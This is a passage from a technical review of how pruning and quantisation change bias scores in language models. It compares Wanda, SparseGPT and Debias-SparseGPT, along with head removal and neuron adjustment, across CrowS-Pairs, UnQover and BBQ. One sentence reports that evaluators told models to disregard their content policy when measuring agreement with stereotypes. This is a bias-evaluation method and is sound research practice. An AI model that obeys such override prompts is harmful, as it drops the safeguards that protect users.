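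CrowS-Pairs, another common test, uses pairs of sentences that are identical except that one fits a stereotype. The score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, and the ideal is 50%.

### What earlier studies found

*The Impact of Inference Acceleration on Bias of LLMs* (Kirsten, Habernal and colleagues, 2024) applied six bias measures to three chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The study used Wanda to remove half the weights, either with no fixed pattern or in the 2:4 pattern, and also tested several kinds of quantisation. The table shows three of the measures, and lower numbers mean less bias.

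| Measure | Model | Unpruned | Half removed freely | Half removed in 2:4 pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with stereotypes | Llama 2 | 22% | 9% | 22% |
| | Mistral | 21% | 98% | 6% |
| | Llama 3.1 | 10% | 12% | 0% |
| Gap between groups in decisions | Llama 2 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| | Mistral | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| | Llama 3.1 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Uneven match with national opinions | Llama 2 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
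| | Mistral | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| | Llama 3.1 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

For the first measure, the researchers told the model to disregard its content policy and asked whether it agreed with stereotyped statements. The second is the gap between the highest and lowest probability of a "yes" when the model makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, about people who differ in age, gender and race. The third is how unevenly the model's answers to survey questions match those of people in different countries.

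Mistral's results show that a single bias test can be misleading. After Wanda removed half its weights without following a fixed pattern, the model agreed with nearly every stereotype, yet its decisions about people were slightly more equal than before. Agreement with stereotypes also depends on how the model chooses words. It rose from 34% to 60% when the model chose with some randomness instead of always taking the most likely word.

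The low scores in the 2:4 column are suspicious. A model that doesn't give a usable answer can't agree with a stereotype, so its score of 0% isn't evidence of fairness. Kirsten and colleagues found that models pruned this way sometimes produced repetitive nonsense or failed to do the task. For Llama 3.1, the share of words not in a dictionary rose from 11% to 25%.

Xu and colleagues had found the same problem with toxicity. Heavily pruned models seemed less toxic because automatic judges often rated broken English as harmless. The study tested magnitude pruning, SparseGPT, Wanda and GBLM-Pruner on the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama 2, removing between 10% and 60% of the weights. Stereotyped answers stayed about as common or became more common, except under magnitude pruning, which damaged the models most.

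With SparseGPT, bias against one group could change considerably from one sparsity level to the next while the average across groups hardly changed. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend reporting each group separately, but *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026) still uses an overall average to indicate a compressed model's trustworthiness.

The earlier paper *A Comparative Study on the Impact of Model Compression Techniques on Fairness* (Ramesh, Chavan and colleagues, 2023) examined models that had been pruned, quantised or distilled, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. It found that compression could worsen fairness, and that the effect depended on both the original model and the compression method. The models it tested were of an older kind, designed to read text but not to write it.

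According to Kirsten and colleagues, Hong and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of risks in compressed models but used only one measure of stereotyping. Hong and colleagues suggested that quantisation had little effect on trustworthiness, but when Kirsten and colleagues tested a quantisation method called AWQ, it more than doubled the gap in decisions for both Llama 2 and Mistral.

Xu and Hu (2022) reported the opposite effect in *Can Model Compression Improve NLP Fairness?* They distilled GPT-2 into several smaller versions. The smaller the version, the less toxic its text was and the less gender bias it showed. Proskurina and colleagues cite this as evidence that pruning can reduce toxicity, but Xu and Hu measured only the perplexity of their pruned models and left toxicity and bias tests for later.

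Even the result for distillation is uncertain. The distilled models wrote little more than half as much text as the original, which gave them fewer chances to write something toxic. *Bridging Fairness and Environmental Sustainability in Natural Language Processing* (2022) also criticises Xu and Hu for relying partly on models that others had distilled and for not accounting for chance differences between training runs.

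### One pruned model, three different results

Proskurina and colleagues pruned nine models with 4 to 9 billion weights each. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 after each method removed one weight from every group of four neighbours (a 1:4 pattern). Higher scores are better on UnQover, BBQ and the knowledge test MMLU, while CrowS-Pairs scores should be close to 50.

| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | UnQover | BBQ | CrowS-Pairs | MMLU |
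|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 30.1 | 76.4 | 61.7 | 63.2 |
| Magnitude pruning | 17.9 | 69.1 | 61.4 | 62.5 |
| SparseGPT | 35.6 | 67.1 | 60.6 | 59.1 |
| Wanda | 42.0 | 68.2 | 62.8 | 56.5 |

The UnQover results suggest that Wanda made Llama much less biased, but the BBQ results suggest that it made the model more biased, and CrowS-Pairs shows almost no change. The tests also disagree on other models. SparseGPT lowered the BBQ scores of eight of the nine models but the UnQover scores of only five, and the two scores moved in opposite directions for five models.

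Magnitude pruning lowered Llama's MMLU score by less than a point but its UnQover score by 12, which shows that a quality test can miss a loss on a bias test.

These figures may not apply to models pruned in the usual way, because Wanda and SparseGPT used StereoSet as calibration text. StereoSet consists of short sentences about stereotypes and contains only about 4,000 different tokens. Proskurina and colleagues chose it because their own method requires sentences in pairs.

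### Adding a bias term to SparseGPT

The Debias-SparseGPT method starts with 4,212 pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they name, such as one saying that women can't drive and another saying the same of men. The two sentences in a pair must have the same number of tokens so that the program can line them up and subtract one's activations from the other's.

Like SparseGPT, the method tries to keep each layer's outputs close to the originals, here for both sentences. It also adds a penalty for changing the difference between them. If X₀ and X₁ are the activations for the two sentences and D = X₀ − X₁, the aim is to minimise

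½ × (‖WX₀ − ŴX₀‖² + ‖WX₁ − ŴX₁‖²) + ‖WD − ŴD‖²

where W is the original matrix and Ŵ the pruned one. This gives a modified Hessian, the matrix from which SparseGPT calculates its scores:

H = X₀X₀ᵀ + X₁X₁ᵀ + 2DDᵀ

SparseGPT would compute the first two terms from the same sentences. The third term raises the scores of weights whose inputs differ between the two groups.

Suppose a layer has two weights of 1, and their inputs, A and B, are active at different tokens. Input A has an activation of 3 in both sentences. Input B has an activation of 4 in one sentence and 1 in the other.

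| | Weight on input A | Weight on input B |
|---|---|---|
| SparseGPT's score | 3² + 3² = 18 | 4² + 1² = 17 |
| Added bias term | 2 × (3 − 3)² = 0 | 2 × (4 − 1)² = 18 |
| Debias-SparseGPT's score | 18 | 35 |

SparseGPT removes the weight on input B because it has the lower score. Debias-SparseGPT keeps that weight and removes the one on input A.

The modified Hessian also changes how SparseGPT corrects the surviving weights, so the correction is meant to preserve the difference between the sentences as well. The method needs about as much memory as SparseGPT because it adds the new term to a matrix that SparseGPT already stores.

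The penalty preserves the original difference whether or not that difference is biased. If the unpruned model already associates women with bad driving, the formula penalizes weakening the association as much as strengthening it by the same amount. The method should therefore stop pruning from adding bias, but nothing in the formula removes existing bias.

### Gains and failures

The next table compares the two methods on all nine models, again with a quarter of the weights removed in the 1:4 pattern.

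| Model | UnQover, unpruned | UnQover, SparseGPT | UnQover, Debias-SparseGPT | BBQ, unpruned | BBQ, SparseGPT | BBQ, Debias-SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 30.1 | 35.6 | 60.5 | 76.4 | 67.1 | 70.7 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 17.4 | 17.8 | 21.5 | 41.6 | 37.0 | 37.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 73.2 | 70.6 | 74.4 | 86.3 | 85.4 | 86.6 |
| Aya Expanse | 33.3 | 23.0 | 23.7 | 55.9 | 57.5 | 55.1 |
| Mistral 0.3 | 35.6 | 28.3 | 29.2 | 71.7 | 65.1 | 64.0 |
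| Phi-4 Mini | 39.9 | 43.4 | 48.5 | 82.8 | 64.2 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 2 | 74.0 | 79.0 | 79.2 | 90.8 | 89.3 | 89.1 |
| Qwen 3 | 66.7 | 61.8 | 65.0 | 90.3 | 85.4 | 83.8 |
| DeepSeek | 27.9 | 17.7 | 20.1 | 37.7 | 33.0 | 33.2 |

Debias-SparseGPT beat SparseGPT on UnQover for every model, though the median gain was only about three points. Proskurina and colleagues write that it also did better on BBQ for every model, but it scored worse on four of the nine in their results. Most of the BBQ differences are small enough to be due to chance. Every BBQ score is a multiple of 0.1, which suggests a sample of 1,000 questions and a standard error of up to about 1.6 points per score.

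Pruning raised Llama's UnQover score from 30.1 to 60.5. This gain is hard to interpret because a method that perfectly preserved the original model would not have changed the score. Proskurina and colleagues suggest that Llama changed so much because it was unsure of its answers. On average, the unpruned model gave its chosen answer a probability of about 55% when it was right and 60% when it was wrong, compared with 96% for Qwen 2.5 when it was right. A small change to Llama's weights could therefore change many answers, and the gain may not be repeatable. When the same method removed a quarter of the weights freely, Llama scored 34.9.

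The bias term helped less after heavier pruning. The table gives UnQover scores, with SparseGPT first in each pair and Debias-SparseGPT second.

| Model | Unpruned | 25% removed freely | 50% removed freely | 50% removed in 2:4 pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 30.1 | 27.3, 34.9 | 27.4, 28.6 | 31.6, 31.6 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 17.4 | 13.5, 14.1 | 16.9, 15.4 | 31.7, 33.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 73.2 | 72.4, 73.4 | 78.4, 80.4 | 28.5, 24.9 |

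When half the weights were removed without a fixed pattern, Llama and Qwen gained one or two points from the bias term, while Vicuna lost more than one. The term also lowered Llama's BBQ score from 49.7 to 46.2, far below the unpruned model's 76.4. With the 2:4 pattern, it made Qwen's UnQover score worse.

Vicuna's score nearly doubled when it was pruned in the 2:4 pattern, probably because it was guessing. Its new score was close to the 33% expected from random answers, and on MMLU, where guessing would score 25, it fell from 48.6 to about 30.

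Better calibration text helped the 2:4 models more than the bias term did. When Proskurina and colleagues added 256 ordinary chatbot dialogues to the sentence pairs, Qwen's UnQover score with SparseGPT rose 14 points to 42.5. Debias-SparseGPT, which adds the bias term, scored about five points higher, at 47.3. Both scores were still far below the unpruned model's 73.2. The 2:4 results matter in practice because 2:4 is the pattern that GPUs can use to run models faster. In the researchers' test, it raised Qwen's writing speed from 27.5 to 73 tokens per second, although skipping half the weights can't by itself explain more than a doubling.

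With the dialogues included, Qwen surprisingly scored higher on gender questions when the pairs were about religion (58.5) than when they were about gender (55.5). The method may have a more general effect than protecting the model against the stereotypes in its pairs.

### Removing heads and adjusting neurons

Other researchers try to remove existing bias by finding the parts of a model that contribute to it. Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-Aware Structured Pruning in Transformers*, remove attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier words when it processes the current one. For each head, they calculate

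effect on bias = bias with the head − bias without it

and do the same for perplexity. They protect the heads that matter most for perplexity, usually 30% of them, and then remove the heads that add most to bias from the rest. Their measure of bias is how much the toxicity of the model's text varies with the group named in the prompt.

The method reduced gender bias in all six models tested, by between 8% for Llama 2 and 39.5% for the small model GPT-Neo. In three small models, removing heads for their effect on gender bias usually also reduced bias about race, nationality and sexual orientation, but it slightly increased religious bias in one of them. Unlike Debias-SparseGPT, this approach measures what the model writes, so it can favour changes that make the model fairer than before. However, it would still count a model that is equally toxic towards every group as perfectly fair.

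Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs*, weaken selected neurons while the model generates text, without changing its weights. They argue that a neuron that contributes to a biased answer in one conversation may carry useful information in another. Their program scores the bias of the conversation so far, traces it to particular neurons and multiplies those neurons' signals by a number between 0 and 1.

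Temporarily weakening neurons lowered bias more than permanently removing them in 11 of 12 comparisons on BBQ. The exception was gender bias in Mistral, where removal lowered the score from 42.8 to 21.5 and temporary weakening lowered it to 26.4. The published formula for the multiplier seems to have the wrong sign, because it weakens the neurons least when the measured bias is highest. The method also doesn't make a model more efficient to run, since it removes no weights and adds a little computation for every token.

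### What carries over to summaries

A stereotyped answer in UnQover is one the text doesn't support, whereas an unbalanced summary can be entirely accurate, so a model can have either fault without the other. For example, a model could answer "not stated" to every question about Susie and Charles but give four of the five sentences in a review summary to the praise. Another model could stereotype Susie and still summarize the reviews in a balanced way.

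The BBQ questions that include evidence are closer to summarisation, because the model has to use what the text says. Xu and colleagues found that as pruning removed more weights, accuracy on these questions fell sharply and the share of stereotyped answers rose. A model that misreads evidence about people may also misread reviews. But finding one fact in a short text is much easier than balancing eight reviews in a summary, so the effect on summaries may not be the same size.

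The survey measure in the study by Kirsten and colleagues covers only the opinions in a model's answers to direct questions. A model whose answers closely match one country's opinions can still summarise everyone's views fairly.

Debias-SparseGPT, head removal and neuron adjustment were not tested on summaries. Xu and colleagues had pruned models summarise news articles, but scored only the overlap with reference summaries. Among the methods covered here, only HGLA was both designed for fair summaries and tested on them.

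Debias-SparseGPT could be adapted to reviews by pairing sentences such as "the footrest is sturdy" and "the footrest is flimsy". The penalty would then help the pruned model distinguish praise from complaints. But it would also preserve the original model's biases, such as Gemma's strong slant towards praise.

Head removal could target the slant directly by measuring the unfair error rate (UER) instead of toxicity. But testing each of the 1,024 heads in the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 on 100 collections of reviews would take about 100,000 summaries, and the effect of a single head might be too small to distinguish from chance.

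A smaller first test would be to prune Llama 3 with SparseGPT and with Debias-SparseGPT, using the same sentence pairs, and compare the two versions' summaries of balanced reviews. Since the bias term would be the only difference, any reliable change in balance would show that protecting a model against stereotypes also affects whose opinions appear in its summaries.
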